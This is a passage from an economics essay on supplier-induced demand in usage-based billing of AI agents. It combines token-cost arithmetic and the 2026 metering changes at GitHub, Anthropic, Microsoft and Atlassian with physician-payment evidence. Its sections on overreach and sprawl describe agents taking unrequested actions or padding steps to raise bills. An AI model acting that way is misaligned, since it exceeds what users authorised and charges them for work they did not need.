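# Supplier-Induced Demand and Usage-Based Pricing of AI Agents

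## How AI agents are billed and what supplier-induced demand means

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a browser. Many companies that sell agents use metered pricing, in which the charge rises with consumption. The customer asks for a result, but the model determines most of the work done to produce it, and the seller trained or chose the model.

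Health economists have studied a similar arrangement for decades. A doctor who is paid for each service also advises patients on which services to have, and so has some influence over demand for those services. Economists use the term *supplier-induced demand* when a better-informed seller leads a buyer to use services that the seller believes are not in the buyer's interest. They still argue about how common this is in medicine. The question is newer for AI agents, and it concerns how models behave as well as how large the bills are. If unneeded work earns money, developers may have a reason to train agents to do more than users intend, or at least less reason to train them not to.

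### One request, from prompt to bill

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an invoicing program prints the wrong date for Australian customers and fix it. The request is perhaps thirty tokens long. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and sellers bill for a model's input and output by the token.

The model receives far more than those thirty tokens. The agent framework is the software that feeds the model context, runs its tools and determines when to ask the user. It adds standing instructions, tool descriptions and often some of the project's files, so the first call might carry 10,000 tokens. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the code for date functions. The framework runs the search and returns the results, the model calls a tool to open a file, and the exchange continues through edits and test runs until the model stops.

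The expense comes largely from processing the same text repeatedly. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the framework usually resends the whole history at every step. If the first call contains C input tokens and each step adds d more, then n steps use nC + d·n(n − 1)/2 input tokens in total. With C at 10,000 and d at 2,000, twenty steps use 580,000 input tokens and forty steps use 1,960,000, more than three times as many.

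Caching partly offsets this, because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, written for customers of the coding assistant Copilot, distinguishes three kinds of token. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, while cached tokens are text saved for later calls or brought back from earlier ones. Prices depend on the model.

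Before it acts or answers, a current model usually also writes out intermediate working, called reasoning tokens, that the user may never see. Sellers generally charge for these tokens at the output rate, the highest of the three. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much computation the model uses for this working.

Suppose fresh input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output $15. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens that stay in the history and 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning that do not, and the tools return 1,500 tokens. The twenty-step repair then costs about 75 cents, including 30 cents for reasoning. Forty steps would cost $1.73. If the main agent starts a second agent to search the code, and that agent takes ten steps from its own 10,000-token start, the cost of the twenty-step job rises from 75 cents to $1.11. The programmer sees the same corrected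 date in all three cases.

A payer can check only part of such a bill. An administrator can see the user, the model and the counts of input, output and cached tokens in GitHub's usage reports, but can't tell from the token counts whether the repair needed twenty steps or eight.

Many buyers never deal in tokens directly because sellers quote prices in credits. One GitHub credit represents one cent's worth of tokens, so the repair would use about 75 credits. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, credits can count actions instead. Collab365's *Microsoft starts metering Copilot agents and Cowork with pay-as-you-go credits* lists five credits for an agent action, two for a generative answer and one for what Microsoft calls a classic answer. The software company Atlassian also uses credits, and the number used depends on the complexity of the interaction, according to its *How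 Rovo credits work*.

Credits can therefore measure different things, which affects the seller's incentives. If each action has a set price, longer reasoning within an action uses more of the seller's computation but brings in no extra revenue, while an additional action brings in five credits. If credits stand for tokens, both longer reasoning and additional actions bring in revenue.

### Who controls the amount

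A single bill can involve as many as five parties. A developer trains the model, an application vendor builds a product around it, and a reseller may sell the licence and manage the account. An employer pays, and an employee types the request. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models and sells agents directly to businesses. The developer and vendor can also be separate companies, as when GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offers Anthropic's models in Copilot.

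The developer has the most influence on how much a task consumes, because training shapes how many steps a model takes and how long it reasons. When GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Copilot in September, it reported that in early testing the new model matched Claude Sonnet 5 on coding tasks with significantly fewer steps, tokens and tool calls. GitHub bills the model at "provider list pricing", so if both models had the same rates, a customer would pay less for the same tasks just by switching models. The example also shows a seller advertising lower usage, which suggests that sellers' incentives do not all favor higher consumption.

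Vendors can also influence token use through the framework. Atlassian says that in its internal benchmarks, agents with access to its store of company context gave answers of 44% better quality with 48% fewer tokens. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a seller's own test in a promotional announcement, but it is unsurprising that the context a framework gives a model affects how long the model has to search for information. Vendors also choose the default settings, which apply to every customer who doesn't change them. In August GitHub (2026) announced a new default effort level, "Balanced", for its automated code reviews.

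The employee can choose a model, word the request well or badly, and stop an agent that seems to be making no progress. But some requests involve no employee. Since October, GitHub has let automated services send requests to Copilot without a signed-in user, and it bills the organisation for them (GitHub, 2026).

Employers and resellers mostly control limits on use and spending. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026), published in the trade publication CRN, reports that a reseller of Microsoft's Copilot can decide who may use the metered services, which ones, and how much they may spend. A spending limit protects the monthly budget but does not reduce the number of tokens used in each task, so a wasteful agent reaches the limit sooner, with less work finished.

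### The move to metering in 2026

Copilot used to count "premium requests", and a quick question could cost the user as much as a coding session of several hours. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of long sessions and that the arrangement was "no longer sustainable". Flat plans elsewhere had the same problem. From 1 June 2026, GitHub replaced premium requests with AI Credits, which customers use up according to the tokens they consume and each model's published rate.

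Subscription prices did not change. Copilot Pro still costs $10 a month and now includes $10 of credits, enough for about thirteen of the 75-cent repairs described above. The business plan costs $19 per user and includes $19 of credits, which a company can pool among its staff. Subscribers who had used up the month's requests could previously keep working with a cheaper model. GitHub ended that, and further use now depends on the customer's credits and budget. A newer option for large customers has no allowance. SoftwareOne's *Partner Licensing Updates*, a reseller's newsletter, reports that since 28 October GitHub Enterprise Cloud users can get Copilot with no seat charge for Copilot itself, and usage is billed from the first request.

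According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, businesses pay a seat fee that buys access but no usage, and the company bills every token separately at the standard rates it charges software developers. Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter* puts the list price of a seat at $20 a month and dates the self-service version to 12 February 2026. Customers on older plans, whose flat fee covered an allowance of usage, move to the new terms when they renew. An employer can set spending limits for the whole organisation or for one person, but cannot opt out of usage-based billing.

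Microsoft's case is less settled. Microsoft argues in its *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) that usage-based charges best fit multi-step agent tasks because the work involved varies so much. It keeps a fixed licence for everyday tasks such as drafting and summarising, and charges for long-running agents by usage. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026) sets out this division in more detail. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for new subscriptions to Copilot Business, the version for smaller companies. For direct purchases it set a start date of 19 October, in a notice reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026). For sales through resellers it first named 2 November, then 1 December. Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (2026) reports that on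 4 November Microsoft postponed the change again, to between January and March 2027.

When a customer buys through a reseller, each of its users can by default spend up to 4,000 credits a month, or about $40. The licence costs between $18 and $32, so a customer who leaves the default in place could spend more on usage than on licences. The reseller can set the limit to zero.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, set 3 December 2026 as the date to start billing on several meters. Customers keep their existing subscriptions and pay extra only for usage above an included allowance. One meter counts credits for Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo. Another counts automation steps. Triggers, conditions, actions, branches and loops can each count as a step, so one run of a workflow may use several. TechRepublic's *Atlassian Will Meter Rovo and Automation Dec. 3* gives the prices as one cent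 per extra credit and 50 cents per thousand extra steps. A further meter is closer to payment by result, because it counts "resolutions", which are requests that an agent completes without passing them to a human.

Agent tasks differ enormously in what they cost to run, and sellers say they use meters so that the price can follow the cost. That reason is good but incomplete, because metering also makes consumption a source of growth for sellers. On Microsoft's latest earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that the number of Copilot customers actively using metered credits had risen by more than 75% in a quarter, Millward reports, and one reseller described explaining metered tools to clients as "definitely a new revenue stream". Neither remark is evidence of padding, since customers may be buying more because the agents are useful to them.

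### The terms from health economics

Three ways of paying for medical care recur in the literature, and each has a rough counterpart among the prices for agents.

Fee-for-service means payment for each service delivered. A cardiologist paid this way bills separately for the consultation, the electrocardiogram and the ultrasound scan, and earns more if the patient comes back for another scan. Metered pricing is the equivalent for AI agents.

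Capitation is a fixed payment per person per period, whatever care the provider gives. A general practice in England receives much of its income as an annual sum for each patient on its list, and that sum doesn't depend on how often the patient visits. A flat monthly subscription to an agent works similarly. The danger with this kind of payment is stinting, which means giving less work or lower quality than the user's need justifies.

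Bundled payment sets one price, or one spending target, for a whole episode of care. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, used such a target for hip and knee replacements between 2016 and 2024. The target covered the operation and the ninety days after discharge, and a hospital could gain money by spending less than the target or lose money by spending more. A fixed price for a finished coding task would be similar, if the buyer and seller could agree on what counts as finished.

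These payment methods matter so much because medical care is often a credence good, a service whose necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A patient whose knee stops hurting after surgery does not know whether exercises would have worked as well. Agent work is only partly like this. The programmer can run the invoicing program and see that the date is right, at least for a task this simple, but cannot tell whether the nineteenth step was necessary without doing the job again in another way.

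Moral hazard is a broader concept than supplier-induced demand. It arises when one party's choices affect another who cannot observe them. In the textbook medical case, a fully insured patient asks for more care than he would pay for himself. Similarly, an employee with a company account may pick the most expensive model for trivial work because the employer pays. The extra use in these cases starts with the user, whereas in supplier-induced demand it starts with the seller. The two can easily occur together, because an employee who never sees the bill has little reason to object to a large one.

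The definition of supplier-induced demand also requires the supplier to act "against its own view of the buyer's interest". A doctor who sincerely but wrongly believes in an operation does not induce demand in this sense, and neither does one who persuades a reluctant patient to have a test that the patient needs. With agents it is harder to say whose view counts. No employee of the developer chooses the twelve unnecessary steps in the invoicing program. The model takes them, perhaps merely because it is not very good at the task. For the term to apply, someone at the provider would have to make a choice about training, defaults or the framework that raises consumption beyond what they believe serves the user, or knowingly leave such a choice in place, and waste alone does not show that they did.

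### Overreach and sprawl

People who complain that an agent "did too much" may mean overreach or sprawl. Overreach means actions that the user neither requested nor authorised. Sprawl means steps, tokens or additional agents that add cost without improving the result. Studies of how often each occurs need to measure them separately, because in practice one can occur without the other.

If the agent working on the invoicing program deletes the wrong file, the company's loss could be enormous. Yet the step containing that short command costs about four cents at the invented prices, roughly the same as any other step. If the agent instead reads one harmless file fifty times, using a step for each reading, the program is unchanged. But the history grows with every reading, and the bill rises from 75 cents to about $3.63.

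A seller paid by volume gains from the rereading but gains almost nothing from the deletion, and may even lose the customer over it. So if metered pricing distorts how agents behave, sprawl is the first place to look. Overreach becomes profitable when the unauthorised action is itself long. For example, the agent might fix the date, then rewrite the whole invoicing module in a different style and write tests for the rewrite. The user pays for the rewrite and the tests without having asked for either. The rewrite might even improve the code, in which case it is overreach but not sprawl.

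## When a provider paid by volume gains from doing more

A seller that bills by volume does not always gain from unneeded work. Extra tokens cost money to produce, and they may tie up hardware that another customer would have paid to use. The seller may also care whether the customer got good value, out of decency or because it wants repeat business. Health economists have long combined considerations like these in a single calculation for doctors, and a simplified version works for AI agents.

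### The provider's choice

Suppose an agent uses x million tokens on a task, and the result is worth B(x) dollars to the user. More work helps a lot at first, then less and less. The user pays p dollars per million tokens, which cost the provider c dollars to produce.

The capacity cost, λ, is what the provider forgoes, per million tokens, by using scarce computing capacity on this task instead of another. The agency weight, α, is how much the provider values a dollar of benefit to the user relative to a dollar of its own profit. Conscience or the hope of repeat business can raise α.

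The provider chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

(p − c − λ)x + α[B(x) − px]

The first part is profit after the capacity cost, and the second is the user's net gain, weighted by α. The provider makes this choice through training and default settings, not task by task, so x is best read as the usual amount of work on tasks of a given kind.

A little more work raises the first part at the rate p − c − λ. It changes the second part at the rate α[B′(x) − p], where B′(x) is the marginal benefit, or what the next million tokens would add to the value of the result. Once the marginal benefit has fallen below the price, this second rate is negative, because the user is paying more for the extra work than it is worth. The provider stops where the two rates cancel out, at p − c − λ + α[B′(x) − p] = 0, which rearranges to:

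B′(x) = p − (p − c − λ)/α

An informed user who could choose the amount would stop where the marginal benefit, B′(x), equals the price, p. The provider instead chooses the amount that user would want if the price were lower by the margin divided by α.

The social optimum, meaning the amount that is best for user and provider together, is at B′(x) = c + λ. The price drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. (This treats what the provider forgoes as the whole cost of using scarce capacity, although other customers who have to wait lose something too.)

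When α = 1, the provider values the user's dollar as much as its own and chooses the social optimum, the amount that is best for the two of them together. If the margin is positive, this is still more than the user would buy. When α is below 1, the provider provides more than the social optimum as well. Its choice approaches the user's only as α becomes very large.

### A worked example

Let B(x) = 20 ln(1 + x), where x is in millions of tokens. The marginal benefit is then 20/(1 + x). The price is $4 per million tokens, the cost is $2, the provider has idle machines (λ = 0), and α is 0.8. The user would stop where 20/(1 + x) = 4, at 4 million tokens. The social optimum is where 20/(1 + x) = 2, at 9 million. Under its rule, the provider stops where 20/(1 + x) = 4 − 2/0.8 = 1.5, at about 12.3 million.

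| Amount chosen | Tokens (millions) | Bill | User's net gain | Provider's profit | Gain and profit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed user's choice | 4 | $16.00 | $16.19 | $8.00 | $24.19 |
| Social optimum | 9 | $36.00 | $10.05 | $18.00 | $28.05 |
| Provider's choice | 12.3 | $49.33 | $2.47 | $24.67 | $27.14 |

The bill triples, and the user loses most of the gain from using the agent. At about 13.3 million tokens the user would be no better off than without it, so this provider stops just short of the point where a customer who understood the bill would leave.

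The last column reflects less badly on the provider. The user and provider together do better under the provider's choice than under the user's own, because a user who is charged twice the cost stops too early. The work between 4 and 9 million tokens is worth more than it costs to produce, so the user's complaint about it is over who gets the money. Only the final 3.3 million tokens are wasteful. They add about $5.75 of benefit but cost $6.67 to produce, and the user is billed $13.33 for them.

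Those tokens still improve the result slightly. Pure sprawl, which improves nothing, is harder to profit from. A million useless tokens cost the user $4 and earn the provider $2 in profit, so a provider gains from them only if its α is below one half. With these numbers, a provider with an α of 0.8 would sell too many second checks of doubtful value but would have no reason to train an agent to reread the same file fifty times.

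### When capacity is scarce

Now suppose the machines are full, so every million tokens spent on this task are unavailable to another customer. If that customer would have paid the same $4 for tokens that cost the same $2, the provider forgoes $2 and λ = 2. The margin after the capacity cost is then zero, so the provider gains nothing by padding the task. Its rule becomes B′(x) = 4, and it chooses 4 million tokens, as the user would.

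At λ = 3 the incentive reverses and the provider stints. This could happen if another customer would pay $5, or if the company had a more valuable use for the hardware, such as training its next model. The rule becomes B′(x) = 4 + 1/0.8 = 5.25, and the provider chooses about 2.8 million tokens, well below the user's 4 million and slightly below the social optimum, which has moved to 3 million. The user's net gain falls by about 70 cents.

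A metered price alone therefore doesn't determine whether a provider has an incentive to do more or less. The incentive also depends on whether capacity is scarce, which is an empirical question and may vary between a busy afternoon and a quiet night. An agent's trained habits don't change by the hour, so the relevant λ for training decisions is an average.

### Three conditions for inducement

In this calculation, the provider induces demand only if it earns a positive margin after the capacity cost, the user cannot judge how much work is needed, and the provider has discretion over the amount. Without the margin, the provider gains nothing by doing more. A user who knew B(x) would see that the work beyond 4 million tokens was not worth its price, and would refuse it or go elsewhere. If the user sets a hard limit at the right amount, the provider cannot act on its incentive, however strong.

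A provider's discretion is a matter of degree, because users can often change a setting but don't bother. In *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) study a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, which the user can keep, change or reject by leaving. The provider's payoff is close to the one above, with a margin on tokens, a weight on the accuracy of the answer and a cost for the time each request takes. Users know exactly how accuracy rises with reasoning. The researchers prove that, under these assumptions, the default affects the amount of reasoning only if users value not having to customise it. Otherwise, users get the amount they would have chosen themselves.

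Even a mild preference for convenience can let the provider sell much more work. If the user in the worked example would give up $1 of net gain to avoid changing the settings, the provider could set the default at about 5.75 million tokens instead of 4 million, and the user would keep it despite a 44% higher bill. Near the amount that is best for the user, extra work is worth almost as much as it costs, so a large change in the amount does the user little harm.

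### Where the physician models are richer

The calculation belongs to a line of physician models that includes McGuire and Pauly (1991). In their general model, a doctor's behaviour depends on the income effect, which is how much less another dollar matters to someone who already earns more. The doctor maximises profit at one extreme, where there is no income effect, and seeks a target income at the other, where the effect is very strong.

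The version for agents has no income effect, because every dollar of profit counts the same, so the provider chooses to sell fewer tokens when the price falls. If p drops from $4 to $3, its margin halves and it chooses 10.4 million tokens instead of 12.3 million. A provider with a target income would instead sell more, because it would need to sell twice as many tokens to keep earning $24.67. A large company with shareholders is probably closer to the profit maximiser, although it might temporarily behave as if it had a target when it is about to miss a revenue forecast.

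McGuire and Pauly also allow for several payers, so a doctor can shift effort towards the patients whose insurers pay best. The model here has one user and one price, and other customers appear only through λ. Johnson (2014) explains in *Physician-Induced Demand* that inducement in the physician models usually has a separate drawback for the doctor. In some of these models, the doctor loses patients or reputation. The agency weight conveniently combines all these restraints into one number, but it hides their sources, which matter once users can choose between providers.

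### What rivals can and cannot prevent

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that providers care only about profit and are restrained only by the possibility that users may choose someone else. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Each provider sets a level of it for each type of task, such as how many answers to generate before picking one. A higher level improves the answers on average and raises the user's bill.

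Users compare providers by the value of the answer minus the bill. A provider's earnings are its market share multiplied by its profit per query. The central assumption is that profit per query always rises with computation, meaning that the provider makes a positive margin on every extra token.

In the paper's opening example, two providers can each use a low or a high level of computation. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

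| Offer | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Value to user after paying | Profit if chosen | Value and profit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

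Provider 1 wins the customer at either level, because even its worse offer beats Provider 2's best. It therefore picks the high level and earns 25 cents instead of 6.25. The user loses 53.75 cents, of which the provider gains 18.75. The other 35 cents is wasted, because the extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents but cost 75 cents to produce.

Provider 2 sells nothing here, but it still limits Provider 1's choices. If Provider 2's low level were 60% accurate rather than 50%, it would offer the user 57.5 cents of value, slightly more than Provider 1 offers at the high level. Provider 1 would then have to return to the low level to keep the customer.

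The general result works the same way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no provider can gain by changing only its own choice. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this market always has one, and that providers reach it if they keep making profitable changes one at a time. When users always pick the best offer, the provider that can offer the most value serves everyone. It uses the highest level of computation at which its offer still beats the best offer any rival could make. In some cases, a rival must also keep a fairly good offer available, even though it earns nothing from it. Otherwise, the leader could use even more computation.

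Competition thus guarantees the user at least as much value as the second-best provider could offer. The best provider could offer more, but it can use up the difference on extra computation that it profits from. The larger its lead over rivals, the more it can use up this way.

The user in this example knows everything in the table and is still overserved, which does not fit the usual account of inducement. Johnson, drawing on McGuire's survey *Physician agency* (2000), points out that a doctor can sell informed patients more than they want by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so excess quantity alone does not prove inducement. Provider 1 makes this kind of offer. An effort setting would solve the problem for a user who knows which level is best, but it would do much less for a user who can't judge how much work the task needs.

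### Fixed prices

A firm with a lead over its rivals would normally raise its price. Provider 1 could stay at the low level and charge just under $1.03, and the user would still prefer it to Provider 2. Its profit would be about 77 cents, compared with about 42 cents if it chose the high level and charged as much as it could there. The waste would disappear, but the user would be left with 37.5 cents rather than 55. In this game, excess computation is a wasteful substitute for a price rise because much of what the user loses is spent on running machines.

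The result depends on the assumption that providers do not set a separate price for each kind of task, which fairly describes current practice. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, observe that providers on platforms that compare models and route queries to them typically charge a fixed price per token, even though the cost of serving a query and the quality of the answer vary with the task. Over longer periods, prices do respond to rivals. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the ratio of reasoning-model prices to ordinary-model prices fell from 83 to 0.51 within two quarters, and attributes this to the entry of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The assumption is therefore reasonable over a few months but doubtful over years. Even so, a lower price per token would not by itself stop a provider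 from using more tokens.

### How large the waste might be

To measure the problem, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a market of nine providers, each serving a small open model from the Llama or Qwen families. The models answered grade-school mathematics questions. A provider could generate between one and 64 answers to each question, and a separate scoring model picked the best. The researchers took token prices from public listings and assumed a 25% markup over cost.

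At equilibrium, the best attainable total benefit was 1.19 times the actual benefit, so users and providers together lost about 16% of what they could have had. The paper's estimate that the market is up to 19% inefficient comes from this ratio. In a second market, with three providers of reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%. The paper proposes an auction as the remedy.

Neither number is an estimate of the waste in agents' bills. The models are tiny by current standards, and answering a school mathematics question is not much like doing a long coding task. The result for reasoning models is especially weak. The researchers could not control how long those models reasoned, so they sorted finished answers into five groups by length and treated the groups as levels of effort. They also discarded answers longer than 2,048 tokens, which removed many of the cases where a provider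 might have been able to pad the answer.

The simulations are more informative about what affects the amount of waste, and how well users choose has a large effect. When users often picked a worse offer by mistake, the mathematics market settled at 32 answers per question. When they chose about as consistently as people do in laboratory experiments, it settled at 16. When they chose almost perfectly, it settled at four, and total benefit was within about 2% of the best attainable. Frequent mistakes seem more realistic for agents, since a programmer who cannot tell whether the nineteenth step was necessary will also find it hard to tell which provider's agent takes fewer unnecessary steps.

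By contrast, the size of the markup made almost no difference. The market settled at 16 answers whether the markup was 25%, 15% or 5%. This is because when every provider has the same percentage markup, profit is a fixed fraction of price, so a smaller markup reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion and doesn't change which choice is most profitable.

In the earlier calculation, a thinner margin does help. With a price of $4 and an α of 0.8, cutting the markup from 25% to 5% reduces the provider's choice from 5.7 million tokens to 4.3 million, close to the 4 million the user would choose. The effect of a thinner margin depends on what restrains the provider. A provider's conscience need not weaken when margins shrink, but its fear of losing a customer does, because each customer is then worth less. If α mostly reflects repeat business, it falls along with the margin, and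 the ratio of the margin to α in the formula barely changes. Thin margins are therefore reassuring only if the provider cares about its users for reasons other than repeat business.

### Does more computation bring more profit?

In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) test the assumption that profit per query rises with computation. They ran open models on 106 programming problems, allowing either one attempt or eight, and measured the hardware each run used. They had price lists for three of the five setups. In those three, when the system handled one problem at a time, going from one attempt to eight multiplied the bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the hardware cost by only 1.3 to 2.0.

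The assumption holds easily here, and a constant 25% markup would understate the gain from extra attempts, partly because the hardware can generate all eight in parallel. An agent mostly has to take its steps in sequence, so the cost of running it probably stays closer to the amount billed.

The extra attempts also did some good. In one run, using a Qwen model with reasoning turned off, they produced 19 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones. For a user who loses $1 from each wrong answer and doesn't mind waiting, Feng and Stiller's formula implies that the extra attempts justified their cost if a correct answer was worth more than about 52 cents. A provider that increases computation to raise revenue may therefore sometimes benefit its users.

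Feng and Stiller also distinguish the firm that sells the model's answers from the cloud company that runs it. If the cloud company takes a share of revenue and bears the running costs, the model firm profits from every additional token without paying to produce it. A cloud company that receives a fixed fee for its capacity prefers fewer tokens, because additional tokens raise its costs but not its income. The two companies behind a single service can therefore want different amounts of work, and how much gets done depends partly on which of them controls how hard the model works.

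Both studies in effect set λ at zero, because neither counts what the hardware could have earned from someone else. Feng and Stiller assign a cost of $2.40 to each hour a processor is busy, to cover capital and hosting, and Artola Velasco and colleagues infer costs from list prices. If λ exceeded the margin, profit per query would fall as computation rose, and the leading provider would choose the lowest level of computation that still kept its customers.

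## What fee-for-service medicine shows

According to the calculation for AI agents, a provider paid by volume will usually do more when its margin rises. Health economists have good evidence that payment changes how much care doctors give, but it is much harder to show that doctors sell care they believe their patients don't need.

### A change in Medicare's fees

Some of the best evidence comes from a change in how Medicare sets fees. Medicare assigns each medical service a fixed number of "relative value units", meant to reflect the resources it takes, and multiplies them by a national dollar amount and a local index of rents, wages and malpractice premiums. In 1997 it merged the 210 areas for which it calculated the index into 89. Wisconsin went from eight areas to one, so fees there generally rose for rural doctors and fell for urban doctors, for reasons unrelated to their patients.

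*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) used these changes as a natural experiment. Neighbouring Minnesota had a single payment area throughout, so rural Minnesota gives some idea of what would have happened in rural Wisconsin without the merger. The study followed the bills of 5% of Medicare's patients from 1993 to 2005. The fee changes were small, averaging a 1.8% rise in the counties that gained and a 1.5% cut in those that lost.

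| Type of care | Change in care for each 1% rise in fees |
|---|---|
| All care, 1997–98 | 0.8% |
| All care, 1999–2000 | 2.0% |
| All care, 2001–05 | 1.5% |
| Elective procedures | about 4% |
| Most other services | about 1% |

In the long run, a 2% rise in fees led to an estimated 3% more care, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to just over 6%. The estimate for 1999–2000 is more precise. Before the merger, the amount of care was not rising faster in the counties that later gained from it, which makes it more likely that the fees caused the change.

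Elective procedures, such as cataract surgery and joint replacement, made up a third of care but about two-thirds of the response. Cancer treatment, dialysis and the repair of broken hips responded little. The formula for AI agents implies the same pattern. If α is below 1, a small rise in price increases the provider's chosen amount by (1/α − 1)/|B″(x)| per dollar, where |B″(x)| is how quickly the marginal benefit falls as work is added. Once surgeons have repaired every broken hip, another repair is worth nothing, so |B″(x)| is large and the fee has little effect. The benefit of cataract surgery declines gradually, from people who can barely see to people with a slight blur, so the fee could change the decision for many borderline patients.

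Doctors did not see more patients when fees rose, and the number of services per patient changed little. Almost all of the increase in care came from more intensive services. Some of it may have come from new equipment. Non-radiologists provided 13% of MRI scans but accounted for most of the growth in scanning, although these estimates are also imprecise. Another scan costs a practice very little once it has bought the scanner, so almost all of the fee is profit.

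It is less clear whether the extra care helped. Among heart patients, a 1% rise in fees led to about 0.9% more care, with especially large increases in procedures that thread a tube into the heart. The same rise was associated with about six fewer deaths per 10,000 patients over four years, but the data are compatible with anything from about 14 fewer deaths to two more. Hospital admissions for heart attacks did not fall. Clemens and Gottlieb describe the health effects as small, which fairly describes their central estimates, but preventing six deaths per 10,000 patients would be worthwhile if the effect were real. Deaths fell only among patients under 75, while the extra care seems to have gone disproportionately to older patients. Billing records also don't measure pain or quality of life.

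### Changing the method of payment

The effects of small fee changes may be a poor guide to what happens when a payer replaces fee-for-service with capitation. *Operating on commission* (Shafrin, 2008) compared the two using an American household survey from 1996 and 1997, whose staff had asked insurers how they paid doctors. Surgery rates were 78% higher when specialists received a fee for each service than when they received capitation or a salary.

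People who expect to need surgery may choose plans that pay doctors for each service, which would exaggerate the difference. Shafrin therefore studied people whose employers offered only one plan, and adjusted for a detailed measure of their health. This deals with much of the problem, but an insurer that pays by capitation may also limit surgery in other ways, such as by requiring approval.

Other comparisons that Shafrin reviews found smaller differences. In one study of three health plans that used both methods, doctors paid per service provided 28% more care than doctors paid by capitation. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned families to plans at random, spending in a prepaid group plan was 72% of spending under fee-for-service. Random assignment prevented sicker families from choosing fee-for-service, but the prepaid plan differed from the others in more than how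 it paid doctors. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

### Higher margins and lost income

When the fee for a service falls, doctors who respond to the profit on each service should provide less of it, while doctors who aim for a target income should provide more to recover what they lost.

American budget forecasters used to assume that doctors would respond to Medicare fee cuts by providing more care, and that the extra volume would offset 30% to 50% of any cut. Clemens and Gottlieb found instead that care moved in the same direction as fees. Their result is an average over fee increases and cuts. They tried to estimate the two separately, because a doctor with a target income might react more strongly to a loss, but the data were too imprecise to show whether the responses differed.

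Falling birth rates are a better test of income recovery because they reduce an obstetrician's income without changing the fee for a delivery. Caesarean sections usually pay better than vaginal deliveries. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1996) studied the decline in American births during the 1970s and found that caesarean use rose most in states where births fell most. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) reports that these estimates imply a 5% fall in obstetricians' income raised the caesarean rate by one percentage point. Obstetricians were probably not just filling idle time, since a caesarean generally takes them less time than a vaginal delivery.

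The two motives can operate together, and which one prevails may depend on how much of a doctor's income the payer provides. *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that some doctors depend heavily on Medicare, so a cut in its fees greatly reduces their income. Patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, are a smaller part of most practices, so the margin on each procedure should matter more than the lost income. Consistent with this, Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999) found that the caesarean rate rose by 0.7 percentage points for every $100 increase in the gap between Medicaid's fees for caesarean and vaginal deliveries.

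That estimate has not held up well. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, a replication with the same data and methods, traced much of the effect to trends that coincided with the fee changes. It put the increase at about one percentage point for an extra $1,000. Obstetricians seem to respond to the margin on a caesarean, but probably only slightly.

*Physician agency in China* (Zhang, 2025) shows that doctors under financial pressure changed the mix of care they provided. It studies township hospitals in two rural counties, where outpatient visits fell by 18% during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The doctors receive bonuses that depend on their hospital's net revenue and typically make up 30% to 40% of their income. The government bans markups on almost all drugs but allows markups of up to 25% on raw herbs used in traditional medicine.

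Prescriptions for these herbs rose from about 2% of visits to a little over 3%, mostly because doctors who already prescribed them often prescribed them even more. The hospital treated insured patients from a fixed annual budget and could keep part of what it didn't spend. Spending per visit for these patients fell by about 7%. The hospital earned a fee for each service to patients who paid for themselves, but doctors did not provide significantly more services to them. Township hospitals have few extra services to offer, and many of these patients probably could not have afforded them.

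Zhang compared the same doctors before and after the outbreak and inferred their loss of income from the fall in visits. Patients may have wanted more herbal remedies during the pandemic. Milder respiratory illness could explain some of the fall in spending, but spending on insured patients with other conditions also fell. If the financial explanation is right, lost income does not always lead to more treatment, because these doctors seem to have provided more where there was a markup and less where the hospital could keep the savings.

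### The search for induced demand

Care can increase after fees rise even if doctors do not induce demand, because patients may already have wanted care that doctors were willing to provide only at the higher fee. Early researchers looked for inducement by comparing places with many doctors and places with few. When more surgeons share the same patients, each surgeon has less work, and those who can create demand might recommend more operations. *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price* (Dzampe and Takahashi, 2021) recounts the best-known result, from Fuchs (1978), who found that places with 10% more surgeons per person had 3% more operations per person.

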